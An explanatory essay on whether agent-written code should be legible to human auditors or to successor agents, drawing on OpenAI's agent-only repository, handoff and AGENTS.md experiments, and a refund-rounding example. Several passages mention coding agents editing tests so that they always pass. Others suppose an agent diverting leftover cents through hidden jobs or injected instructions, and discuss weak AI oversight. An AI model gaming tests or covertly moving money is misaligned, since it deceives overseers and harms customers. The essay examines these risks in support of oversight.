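# Should agent-written code be legible to human auditors or to successor agents?

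## The two readers of agent-written code

A coding agent is an AI model that reads, edits, runs and tests the code in a software project with little step-by-step direction. Agents now write a large share of new software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each put the AI-written share of their new code at 75% or more. Another agent often has to read that code to extend or repair it, and sometimes a person has to read it to decide whether to trust it. Engineers and safety researchers disagree about which reader the code should suit.

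### What happens in one session

A coding agent works in a repository, which holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. When a person types a request, the agent starts a loop. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, divides the loop into three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. An agent asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Each result goes back into the model's input and shapes the next step. One such run is called a session.

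During a session the model works from its context window, the body of text it can take in at once. The window holds the request, the files the agent has opened, the output of its commands and any standing instructions. When the window fills up, Claude Code condenses the conversation into a summary, and detailed instructions from early in the session may drop out. A new session starts with a fresh window and none of the earlier conversation. (A user can reopen an old session and continue it with its history, but that doesn't help a colleague who starts a new one on a different machine a month later.)

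Nothing carries over to the next session except text that someone has left where the agent will load it or find it. Most of that text is the code. Many repositories also have a file of instructions for working there, which goes into the agent's context. The common format is AGENTS.md. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) explains that such a file can cover where the relevant code lives, which commands to run, which files need special handling and what must be true before a change is complete. The format has no required fields (Agentic AI Foundation, *AGENTS.md*), so the contents depend largely on who writes the file. Claude Code also keeps some notes of its own and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first, at the start of each session.

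Handoff notes record what a session changed, tried and tested. Siddharth Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, used a progress file for these notes when he had an agent build a cosmology program over several days. The file is meant to record failed approaches and why they failed. One sample entry in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) records that an equation solver didn't work for the problem and names its replacement. He warns that without such entries, later sessions will try the same failed approaches again.

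An agent can't reach anything outside these files unless someone gives it access. Lopopolo (2026) writes in *Harness engineering* that what an agent can't access in context "effectively doesn't exist", and he includes chat threads, shared documents and knowledge in people's heads. If a finance department settles its rounding policy over lunch and nobody writes it into the repository, the agent in the next session will have to guess the policy.

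### From edit to merge

An agent normally works on a branch, a separate line of development, and saves its edits there in steps called commits. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into another one, usually the main version of the code. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists what the reviewer gets: a description of the change, its commits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. The most familiar automated checks are tests, which run a piece of the code on a known input and compare the output with the expected one. The reviewer reads the diff, comments on particular lines, and either asks for changes or approves. After approval, someone merges the pull request, which makes the change part of the project.

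None of these steps strictly needs a person. The same agent can write the code, its tests and the description of both. GitHub takes some precautions with its own agent, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for a change cannot provide one, so someone else must. By default, Copilot's changes also do not trigger the project's automated workflows, because those workflows can have access to secrets. GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to edits in the files that define these workflows.

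Since September 2026, however, administrators have been able to count a Copilot review toward the required approvals, as GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced. The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. Where it is on and the repository requires a single approval, a pull request can pass review without a human reading it. A human approval also means little if the reviewer didn't understand the change, and Bodkin and colleagues call approval of AI-written output without comprehension meaningless.

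AI safety researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term for cases where a designer can judge the right behaviour but can't practically do so often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. Staff could check the robot's work by saying whether they had lost anything, but nobody can ask them about every object on the floor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Most of the proposed methods use AI to help the overseer. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, breaking the dispute down until it depends on a claim simple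 enough for a human to judge (Li, Xun and colleagues, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, 2026). For code, the 2016 version of the problem is probably more pressing at the moment. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output is beyond expert understanding.

### Legible to whom, and for what

Code is legible when a particular reader can easily use it for a particular task. In *Back to the Future*, Wang and Barr (2026) print a well-known routine for finding the day of the week, which hides a table of month offsets inside a string of characters. A programmer can call the routine without trouble, but one who suspects that an offset is wrong has to decode the string to check it.

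A successor agent is a session that continues work on code an earlier session wrote. It does best to assume that the earlier session cooperated by naming functions for what they do, writing tests that capture the intended behaviour and leaving honest notes. This assumption can be wrong in places, but a successor that rechecked everything would get no benefit from the notes.

A human auditor examines code to decide whether it can be trusted, with no plan to extend it. The auditor wants to know whether the writer made mistakes or misled, so they can't begin by assuming that the writer did neither, and they have to check even reassuring comments. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that coding agents fill in intent that the request left vague and may modify their own tests. Li and colleagues note that even slightly misconfigured training environments often lead AI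 systems to edit test cases so that they always pass. An account can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) notes, about oversight in general, that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how an overseer interprets it.

The two readers have a lot in common. Wang and Barr argue that readable code lets people review an agent's output safely and helps agents maintain it, partly because such code tends to take up less of a limited context window. Clear names and short functions help both readers. Problems arise when one reader needs to know something that the other doesn't.

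### A missing cent

Take a shop that sells three items together for $10.00. The manager asks an agent to add partial refunds to the payment service, so that a customer can send back one item and keep the others. The agent writes this, in Python:

```
def refund_for_item(order):
    return order.total_cents // len(order.items)
```

The double slash divides and drops the remainder, so a third of 1,000 cents comes out as 333. The refund for each item is therefore $3.33, and a customer who returns all three gets $9.99, one cent less than the $10.00 they paid. The agent also writes a test that checks for a $3.33 refund on one item from a $10.00 order, and the test passes.

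Programmers have long known about this problem. Martin Fowler's *Quantity* (2004) has the same sum with $100, where three shares of $33.33 make $99.99. Fowler advises finding out what policy applies. Often somebody should get the extra penny and it doesn't matter who, and the programmer can build that rule into the code that represents money. The PHP library Money does this by handing out the remainder until none is left, and Money's *Allocation* gives the example of $8.00 divided into $2.67, $2.67 and $2.66. The same method would divide the shop's $10.00 into $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33. The manager never mentioned a leftover cent, though, and the agent had to do something with it.

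Next month another session gets the job of adding refunds as store credit. To do it well, this successor needs to know:

- Where the rounding rule lives. If the rule is in `refund_for_item` alone, the successor can call that function. If there is a second copy in the code that writes customers' receipts, it has to change both or they will disagree.
- Which tests fix the rule, because a failing test means either that the new work has broken something or that the old behaviour was never intended.
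- What the first session tried. Perhaps it began with ordinary decimal fractions, ran into rounding errors and switched to whole cents. A successor that doesn't know this may well switch back.

The auditor comes to the same pull request with other questions:

- Can money go missing? The auditor wants the total of all refunds on an order set against the original charge, for any price and any number of items, and wants to know whose account ends up with the difference.
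- Can too much money go out? A server that receives the same request for a partial refund twice will pay it twice, according to Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds*, whereas it rejects a second full refund for exceeding the charge. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* has a similar limit: several refunds on one charge are fine as long as their total stays within it. With only that limit in place, a doubled refund of $3.33 takes $6.66 out of a $10.00 order and nothing stops it.
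- Does the change do anything that nobody asked for? The auditor looks for things like a new scheduled job, an edited workflow file or an old test with a looser condition.

An engineering post from the e-commerce company Shopify calls the amounts left over from rounding "hanging pennies". In the film *Office Space*, the characters transfer these pennies to their own accounts. At a bank where a developer's father introduced software in the late 1970s, they piled up in a separate account and later went to the IT team as bonuses. Shopify recommends marking every rounding step with a comment or a variable name so readers can see where the code loses precision. This is good practice and works well for a successor agent, but it doesn't tell an auditor where the money went.

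Suppose the first session left its work tidy. The rule is in one well-named function, the test expects $3.33, and the handoff note records that refunds split the order total evenly and round down. The session that adds store credit finds all this quickly, reuses the function and carries the mistake into a second feature. It has little reason to doubt the figure, because the test makes it look deliberate. The auditor gets much less out of the same material. The note is true and the test passes, but the fault only appears when three refunds are added up, and neither the note nor the test covers that total. `refund_for_item` would also look the same if a scheduled job elsewhere in the pull request moved the leftover cents into a private account.

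Code can also be easier to audit than to extend. Suppose the session wrote messy code, with rounding in four places under unhelpful names, but sent every refund through one short check at the end. The check blocks any refund that would take the total refunded above the original charge. When the last item is returned, it also blocks the refund unless the total matches the charge to the cent. After reading perhaps twenty lines, an auditor who confirms that no refund can bypass the check knows that a fully refunded order can't come up a cent short. Searching the rest of the code for anything nobody asked for would still be slow. But to add store credit, the successor has to work through all four places where the code rounds, and nobody has written down why they differ.

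### The question and three answers

A careful writer could serve both readers of the refund code with a tidy function, a full note and a check on the total. But each takes effort to write and attention to read, so across a large codebase someone has to decide which reader comes first when their needs conflict. There are three main answers.

One answer is that agents should write code for successor agents, since agents will do most of the later work on it. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, whose product consists entirely of agent-written code, asks that its code be correct, maintainable and "legible to future agent runs".

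Another is to write for the human auditor, on the ground that people cannot vouch for code they are unable to read.

The last option is to write the code to suit the agents and give the auditor something separate, such as a specification (a statement of what the program must do), a proof, or an explanation that a weaker checker can verify without being fooled.

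## The case for writing code for successor agents

The fullest argument for putting the agent first comes from Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, which has tried it. In late August 2025, the team started with an empty repository and a rule that no person would write any code. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, including the product, tests, documentation and internal tools, all written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work, and the agents opened and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product.

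In Latent Space's April 2026 podcast interview, *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that for the first month and a half, working with Codex was ten times slower than doing the work himself. Whenever Codex failed at a task, the engineers worked out which tool, document or smaller building block it lacked and had Codex make it.

### Why the agent comes first

The argument starts from the scarcity of human attention. A company can run as many agents as it will pay for, so the scarce resource, Lopopolo told Latent Space, is "the synchronous human attention of my team". His engineers averaged 3.5 pull requests each per day. Reading all of those closely would have left little time for anything else, and reading the million lines would probably have taken much longer than the agents took to write them.

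The other premise is that an agent knows only what it can access in context. Anything the next session needs therefore has to be in the repository, somewhere the agent can find it without reading everything else.

If agents do nearly all the reading, and people couldn't keep up anyway, it makes sense to organize the code for the agents. The team accepts code that doesn't always match human taste, as long as it is sound and later agents can read it.

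When some early users had performance problems, Lopopolo's team asked them for a trace, a detailed recording of what the program had been doing. The engineer on call spent an afternoon with Codex building a polished tool to display the trace on screen. This made the debugging legible to a person, but only kept that person in the loop. Lopopolo told Latent Space that building the tool was a mistake, because the engineer could have given the raw file to Codex and had an answer in about five minutes.

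Others at OpenAI hold a milder version. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads Codex, compares a component to a box, according to Long Yue's report of a podcast interview (2026) on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. He says engineers should agree on what the box does and which conditions must always hold, but after that they needn't care much about what happens inside. On this view, people still have to understand each component's boundaries but can leave the rest to agents.

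### How the team works

The team began with one big AGENTS.md, and it failed. The file took up context that the agent needed for the task and the code, and it filled with old rules that nobody maintained and no program could check. The team cut it to about 100 lines and now uses it as a table of contents. An agent reads it at the start of a session and follows its pointers to whatever the task requires.

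The pointers lead to a folder of documents that the team keeps under version control with the code. The folder holds design documents, a map of the architecture and a file that grades the quality of each part of the product. For complex work, the agents also write execution plans with a log of progress and decisions, and the finished plans stay in the repository next to the active ones. In the refund example, the agent adding store credit could learn from a finished plan that the agent in the first session had tried decimal fractions and given them up.

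Documents alone didn't keep the code consistent, so the team also imposed a fixed structure. Each business area has the same layers, from data types to the user interface, and dependencies between layers can run in only one direction. Each area uses a single interface for shared concerns such as login. Linters, programs that scan code for broken rules without running it, enforce this structure, along with naming conventions and limits on file size. Codex also wrote the linters. Their error messages include instructions for fixing the problem, so the agent gets them when it breaks a rule.

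By April the repository had around 500 packages, which Lopopolo conceded was excessive for a normal team of seven. He gave Latent Space two reasons for having so many: each engineer runs so many agents that they would otherwise get in one another's way, and an agent moving between packages has less to read if they follow the same pattern.

Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents for reviews, responds to their comments and repeats this until the agent reviewers are satisfied. People can review a pull request but don't have to. At first, the agent that wrote the code gave in to every comment, and the reviews sometimes went on without end. The team then told the reviewing agents to lean towards merging and let the agent that wrote the code refuse or postpone requests. That fixed the problem, though it presumably also lets through some changes that a stricter reviewer would have stopped.

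Few checks can block a merge, and when a test fails intermittently the agents often run it again later and don't hold up the change. Lopopolo's defence is that corrections are cheap and waiting is expensive when agents produce far more than people can look at. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a slower project. People haven't left entirely. They look at a sample of the code after it has merged, decide when to cut a release, and approve a quick trial of the app's main functions before it goes out. (The software company StrongDM goes further and bans human review of code.)

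At first the engineers spent every Friday removing what they called "AI slop". They have since written their preferences down as rules, and agents regularly scan the code for violations and propose small fixes. Most fixes take a person less than a minute to review. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), an account of a later interview with Lopopolo, reports that the next scan uses the engineers' approvals and rejections. The team also turns incidents into rules. When a missing timeout set off an alert, Lopopolo asked Codex to add the timeout and to update the reliability document to require one for every network call.

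Tessl also reports that new engineers made the team faster within two weeks, whereas newcomers usually slow a team down for months. Lopopolo attributes this to new engineers working through Codex from the first day, with the team's accumulated judgement already in its context. This is probably the best practical argument for the approach, because writing for agents forces a team to record that judgement.

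### What the code leaves out

OpenAI's account has no comparison group, so it can't show how much all this documentation contributed. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) ran a controlled experiment on one part of the question, measuring how much extra work a successor has to do when it inherits the code without the history behind it.

They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real software issues, choosing ones that would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. An agent running the model Qwen started on each task. The experimenters froze its work at up to three points:

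- after its first edit to the source code (75 cases)
- after the first result from a test or similar check that followed an edit (75 cases)
- after its first edit in response to a failed check (31 cases, since many runs never got that far)

This produced 181 handoff points. At each one, a successor received the original task and the half-finished repository, either alone or with one of three additions: the raw trace (a full log of the first agent's commands, results and edits), a free-form summary of that log, or a structured note with fixed fields. Three models (Qwen, Gemma and Devstral) each served as the successor in all four conditions, so there were 181 × 4 × 3 = 2,172 runs.

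KC and Budathoki measured effort in agent events, which are the agent's actions and the results that come back. The table gives the median number of events per run, followed by the share of tasks that passed the official tests at the end.

| Successor | Code only | Raw trace | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 events, 46.4% | 41 events, 52.5% | 53 events, 51.4% | 55 events, 50.8% |
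| Gemma | 49 events, 42.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 33 events, 44.2% | 39 events, 43.6% |
| Devstral | 175 events, 34.3% | 73 events, 49.2% | 123 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

Every kind of history saved work. The median number of events fell by 20% to 59%, and the total amount of text the models processed fell by 42% to 63%. Even the raw trace reduced the total, although it made the successor's first prompt about twelve times as long, because the successor then explored much less. The smallest saving, for Gemma with structured notes, is uncertain. When KC and Budathoki compared matched pairs of runs, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction ran from 1% to 18%.

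The gains in solved tasks were less consistent. The raw trace produced a statistically significant gain with all three successors, but the two kinds of notes did so only with Devstral. Notes made almost no difference for Gemma, which did very slightly worse with them on tasks still unfinished at the handoff.

Devstral solved 17 more tasks with a summary than with the code alone. Of those, 13 came from the 61 handoff points where the first agent's code already passed the tests, so the successor only had to leave it working. Devstral ended up with a failing version in 14 of those 61 cases when given the code alone, but in only one when given the summary. A successor evidently can't easily tell from a repository whether the work is finished, why the files were changed, or whether anyone has tested the result.

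The code left out the most information when the first agent had already failed at something. Successors with only the code needed the most effort at handoff points after a failed check, where Devstral took a median of 191 events. The raw trace raised Devstral's success rate at those points from 19.4% to 38.7%. This fits Mishra-Sharma's warning about unrecorded failures, since an abandoned approach often doesn't appear in the final code, however clear that code is.

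These results are for a successor continuing another agent's half-finished work on a single issue. The session that adds store credit starts with a finished feature, passing tests and a pull request description, so it may lose less by having no other history. All three models were also small enough for a research group to run on its own machines, and a stronger agent might reconstruct the missing history more easily. Within that setting, the basic pattern seems solid. When the experimenters also used each of the three models as the first agent, in 6,120 runs, the raw trace reduced the median number of events in all nine pairings.

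### Do instruction files help?

Controlled tests of files that give agents standing advice for every session have been discouraging, although such files ought to help if notes from one session help the next. Agent makers recommend these files, and many agents have a command that generates one.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent attempted the tasks with no file, with the developers' file and with a file it had generated. They also used 300 tasks from popular repositories that had no such files, so for these they could compare only the generated file with none.

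The generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on average in the popular repositories and 2% in the others. The developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. But the generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

The agents did act on the instruction files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. With a file, they also ran more tests and read more of the code. The repository overview that most files contain didn't help. Agents with an overview took about as many steps to reach a file that needed changing as agents without one. One model took more because it searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes several times, even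 though the text was already in its context.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result for Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of its attempts without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex succeeded in 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. These results are weak evidence on their own because the experiment was small. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference. His analysis of the near misses is more useful. In one task, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that waited for a failure and then tried again. No fact about the repository would have prevented this error, because the agent had chosen the wrong design.

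Khatri did find one case where an instruction file seemed to save time. The file warned that the repository's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt on average. With the full file in its context, it did so 2.44 times and finished about 23% sooner. This result comes from only five tasks, and Khatri calls it exploratory. But an agent that isn't told how long the suite takes can find out only by running it.

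Lulla and colleagues had reported that instruction files reduce running time and output, which seems to contradict the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found. Khatri suggests that the two groups tested different families of agent, and that a file can make a visible difference only on tasks that are borderline for the agent. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex with two models as well as Claude Code. The files themselves may matter more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide that reviews both experiments, points out that a short command specific to one repository could prevent a failed search and lower the total cost, even though it takes up context in every session. It advises teams to measure whether a standing file is worth having instead of assuming that it is.

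The results of the handoff experiment and the instruction file tests can be reconciled. A handoff note can record the result of a failed attempt, which the successor can't easily find out otherwise, while an overview mostly repeats what an agent would discover by searching the files. The evidence therefore supports writing down what an agent can't learn from the code, and gives much less support to describing the code itself. This is some evidence against OpenAI's 100-line map, although neither experiment included a repository with a million lines and an indexed library of design documents behind the map, where pointers may well be more useful.

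The labs' guidance on notes between sessions mostly agrees with this. Justin Young of Anthropic advised in November 2025 that the first session should set up the environment and its documentation. Each later session should work on a single feature and leave a "clean state", which Adobe summarises, in a guide to reading on agents, as code fit to merge into the main branch. A successor that starts from a clean state avoids the worst situation in the handoff experiment, where the first agent had stopped halfway through a repair. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) credits this earlier work and a set of visual design instructions with raising Claude's performance well above its baseline. In OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, one stage writes a file called `codex_handoff.md` for the agent that will make the changes.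 The file contains a diagnosis, ranked recommendations and supporting evidence, and the developer chooses whether a person reviews the changes.

### Can people read the notes?

These notes are in ordinary language and short enough to read, so writing for successors might also serve auditors. In the handoff experiment, a structured note added roughly 3,000 characters, about a page, to the successor's prompt. The raw trace added around 80,000, and few auditors would read that much for every change.

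Checking the notes is harder. KC and Budathoki's structured note had two parts. Ordinary code filled in the first from the logs: which files had changed, the last test command the agent ran and its result. A person can rerun that command and compare the results. A model wrote the second part, which described the problem, the remaining uncertainty and the recommended next step. To check that part, a person would have to read the code, which the note was supposed to make unnecessary.

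Notes can also omit important information. In one task, the structured note didn't make clear whether the first agent's fix had passed its tests, and the successor failed, while successors given the summary or the raw trace succeeded. KC and Budathoki also saw successors trust a mistaken interpretation and follow it to a dead end, even though every prompt told them to treat the notes as history and verify them. An auditor reading the same notes could make the same mistake, but the experiments didn't include human readers, so how often this would happen is unknown.

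In a good note on the refund code, the part drawn from the logs would accurately list the changed file and a passing test. If the agent had noticed that splitting $10.00 into thirds leaves a cent over, it could have recorded that under remaining uncertainty, which would have helped both the auditor and the successor agent. But the note would look complete even if the agent had missed the problem or chosen not to mention it. Separating the part drawn from the logs is still worthwhile, because the agent under audit doesn't write it. The progress files and decision logs that Anthropic and OpenAI describe don't generally make that separation.

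Lopopolo does want something he can understand himself. He expects the agent to attach a video of the working feature to its pull request, and told Latent Space that it should "compress that full trajectory in a way that is legible to me". A video can quickly show that a button works, but a video of the refund screen would show a customer getting $3.33 back, which would look fine even if the code behind it were wrong.

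### Old notes, copied mistakes and lost oversight

Notes go out of date, and an agent that trusts an outdated one may be worse off than an agent with none. Lopopolo raises this objection himself when he calls the first AGENTS.md a "graveyard of stale rules". The team now automatically checks that the documents are current, cross-linked and correctly structured. A "doc-gardening" agent also looks for documents that don't match what the code does and proposes corrections.

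A gardening agent, whose job is to fix documents, deals with much of the problem, but it tends to treat the code as the authority. Suppose a design document in the shop's repository states that the refunds on an order must add up to the original charge, and the agent finds that the refunds on a $10.00 order come to $9.99. It could report a bug, but it might well rewrite the document to allow for the missing cent. The code, the test and the document would then agree, so the next session would have no mismatch to alert it to the bug.

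Lopopolo reports that Codex copies patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, and that the code inevitably drifts as a result. The same copying produces the uniformity that the team relies on, because agents pick up good and bad patterns in the same way. The linters and cleaning agents catch only the bad patterns that somebody has recognised and described. The even split of refunds looks like good practice, so it would probably spread. In experiments where agents repeatedly extended their own code, the code deteriorated.

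Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, raised a different objection a few days after OpenAI published its account. In *Harness Engineering – first thoughts* (Böckeler, 2026), she observes that all the measures in the account aim at internal quality and maintainability, and she finds no verification that the software does what it should. She also notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Her first point is slightly too strong, because Lopopolo describes agents that reproduce a bug in the running app, fix it and then operate the app again to confirm the repair. But the same agents decide what counts as correct behaviour whenever the request leaves it open, as the manager's request for refunds did. Apart from the engineers' acceptance criteria and the trial before each release, the account describes little that would catch a wrong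 decision of that kind.

How much this matters depends on the product. Lopopolo's is a desktop app with a cloud backend, which his team had released only to colleagues and a few outside testers when he wrote about it. He told Latent Space that it doesn't need the reliability of infrastructure and that starting from an empty repository made a difference. The ease of correcting mistakes is a fair argument for having few merge gates in an app like that. The argument is weaker for a payment service, because a shop may have sent out thousands of wrong refunds by the time an agent corrects the code, even if the correction takes only minutes.

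With this approach, the engineers also know less about the system. Lopopolo said in the same interview that he had often lost track of what the code looked like. A colleague once replaced the connection between Codex and the app's browser controls with a small program of a different design, and Lopopolo kept using it without noticing the change, which he told Tessl he found shocking. The team meets for 45 minutes every day to stay informed, which takes seven people more than five hours of combined working time. Some of the time they save by not reading code goes into telling each other what it now does.

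Later reports mostly concern speed. In Tessl's June 2026 account, output rose from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week as the models improved. The first figure looks like a mistake, because OpenAI's post and the April interview both give 3.5 per day. At 3.5 per week, the team would have needed about twenty engineers to reach 1,500 pull requests in five months. The true increase was probably fourfold, from about 17 a week to 70. Neither interview includes a defect rate or any measure of whether the code has become harder to change.

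Another team at OpenAI has since worked under a similar rule. Brian Yang told a software conference in November 2026 that agents had written all the code for ChatGPT's advertising product, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). His team used several layers of tests, isolated the agents' environments and reviewed pull requests in batches. He still listed sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents among the things that go wrong, and advised other companies to adopt the method gradually.

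Lopopolo wrote in February that OpenAI doesn't yet know how the architecture of a fully agent-written system holds together over years. His repository was less than ten months old when he gave the June interview, and most software that people worry about auditing is much older.

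## The case for writing code for human auditors

For most of the history of programming, the standard advice was to write for people. Harold Abelson and Gerald Jay Sussman gave the best-known version in the *Preface to the First Edition* of their textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* (1985), where they said that programmers must write programs "for people to read, and only incidentally for machines to execute". This was a principle for an introductory course that 600 to 700 students took each year, most with little or no training in computing. They wanted these students to see a programming language as a way to express ideas about method as well as a way to make a computer do something.

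Unlike the machines of 1985, which could only execute a program, a coding agent can also use the program's comments and well-chosen names. The old distinction between human readers and executing machines therefore no longer settles whom to write code for.

### A theory in people's heads

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gives a deeper reason to keep people involved. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that the main product of programming is the understanding programmers build as they work, and that the program text is secondary. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, he calls this understanding a theory. A person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

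A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain which part of the world each piece of it deals with and why the piece is the way it is. When asked for a change, they can see what the change has in common with things the program already does. Naur thought no document could fully convey this, because people recognise such similarities much as they recognise faces or tunes, without rules they could write down.

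His main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated program text, a lot of written design discussion and personal advice from group A. Even so, several of its major proposals for the extensions made no use of facilities that were already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. They relied instead on patches that would have ruined the design. Group A spotted this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without that help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but "amorphous additions of many different kinds" had made it useless.

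In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. People notice the death only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. He calls it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone, and advises a new team to discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

A coding agent's understanding of a program lasts only as long as its session, so on Naur's account, a codebase that only agents have worked on dies at the end of every session. Each successor is like group B, with the documents but no one from group A to ask. It may add store credit in a way that passes every test but damages the design, and it would have no way to tell.

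This is probably too pessimistic about agents. Naur insisted that only humans can hold a theory, but he had never seen a machine explain a program or answer questions about it. Agents now do both fairly well, which by Ryle's standard should be some evidence that they hold a theory. In KC and Budathoki's handoff experiment, successors with only the code still solved between a third and a half of their tasks. Those tasks were small, though, and Naur was writing about large programs that people keep changing for years. The compiler in his example took a decade to decay, and no codebase written entirely by agents is that old.

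Naur's argument is also a problem for people who want readable code. A human auditor who didn't work on a program is in group B's position too, however clear the code is. Naur's remedy was for newcomers to work closely with people who already had the theory, which can't happen if no person ever had it. His argument supports keeping people involved in the design more than it supports making the finished code easy to read.

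### What training rewards

Safety researchers who want legible code begin with how developers train coding models. Developers can fairly easily reward a model for code that passes tests or that raters like. Rewarding code that a person can follow and build on is much harder, because developers need a way to measure those qualities during training. Models therefore learn to finish tasks, and the easiest solution may be one that people struggle to understand.

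The reason for oversight doesn't go away as models get better at programming. Even if a model writes better code than any person, somebody should be able to verify what it does and intervene when it goes wrong.

A reliable measure of readability that is easy to compute would help, since developers could use it to reward readable code in training. Wang and Barr built one partly for this purpose. It is a weighted sum of eleven measurements, such as the length of the longest line and how hard the names are for a language model to predict. Across six collections of code that people had rated, 1,100 samples in all, its rankings had an average correlation of about 0.63 with the human ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That was better than earlier methods but leaves plenty of room for error. Readability measures can also rate bad code highly. All five developers who rated the day-of-week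 routine with the hidden table gave it the lowest possible mark, yet four established readability models placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles. Wang and Barr's measure correctly rates that routine as difficult, but a coding model trained to score well on the measure might still find other bad code that it rates highly.

### Why not just run it?

People can also supervise code without reading it, by running it, looking at the results and having an agent fix whatever is wrong. This works for faults that show up in the results.

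Suppose a researcher has agents compare several methods for making a model safer, and the scoring code contains a bug that overstates how well one of them works. The automated tests pass because they only check that data flows through the program properly. The researcher sees a promising result and moves on. They would probably have looked for a bug if the result had been disappointing, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones that produce the results people hoped for. In safety research, such an error could lead a company to release a dangerous model.

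A specification doesn't fully solve this, because it leaves out requirements that nobody thought to state, and programmers discover many of these only while writing the code. Deciding whether the code does what its author wanted therefore takes judgement. A proof checker can replace that judgement for a mathematical proof written in a formal language, but most experimental code has no equivalent. Documentation from the agent that wrote the code can help a reviewer navigate it, but it isn't independent evidence. On this view, anyone who wants to stop reading the code should first show that whatever replaces reading reliably catches such errors.

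Reading code has limits too, since nobody can predict from a training program's source code how the trained model will behave. But a reader can establish whether an experiment measured what it was meant to measure, and its results are worth little if it didn't.

### How much there is to read

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how far human reading would fall behind if AI systems did AI research on their own. He assumes 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second:

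10,000 × 1,000 = 10 million tokens per second, or about a trillion per day

A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would read 600 million words a week, or roughly 100 million a day. The agents would write about 10,000 times that much. Lermen projects that this ratio will reach about a million by 2030 if the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing capacity.

However, most of those tokens would be reasoning and false starts, much of which a code auditor can skip. The figures from Lopopolo's team better indicate the amount of code alone. A million lines in five months is about 9,500 lines per working day, or 1,400 for each of seven engineers, not counting lines that the agents wrote and later replaced. Reading 1,400 lines carefully would take an engineer most of the day. After the probable fourfold rise in output, each engineer would have more than 5,000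 lines to read per day, if the changes stayed the same size. That is already too much, though nowhere near a factor of 10,000.

Lermen concludes that people will need AI systems to monitor and condense the work before they see it. He doubts that this is safe, because alignment research has not yet produced an overseer that people can trust. Agents looking for efficiency might also adopt methods that make their reasoning harder to read.

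His estimate can support opposite conclusions about code. If people can read only a tiny fraction of it, that fraction should be easy to understand. But making all the code twice as readable would barely narrow a gap of 10,000, so someone has to decide what is worth reading, and that depends on the purpose of the audit.

### Five purposes of an audit

The most familiar purpose of an audit is finding mistakes. An auditor of the refund code has to see that the division drops a remainder and realise that the shop cares where the remainder goes. Plain code helps a lot with this, because nobody has tried to hide the mistake.

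Finding deliberate harm is harder. An agent might divert the leftover cents because an attacker hid instructions in something it read or because its training left it with goals of its own. The auditor has to look beyond the files mentioned in the pull request description. Readable code is less useful here, since the agent decides what to make clear. It is more useful if only a few places in the code can move money.

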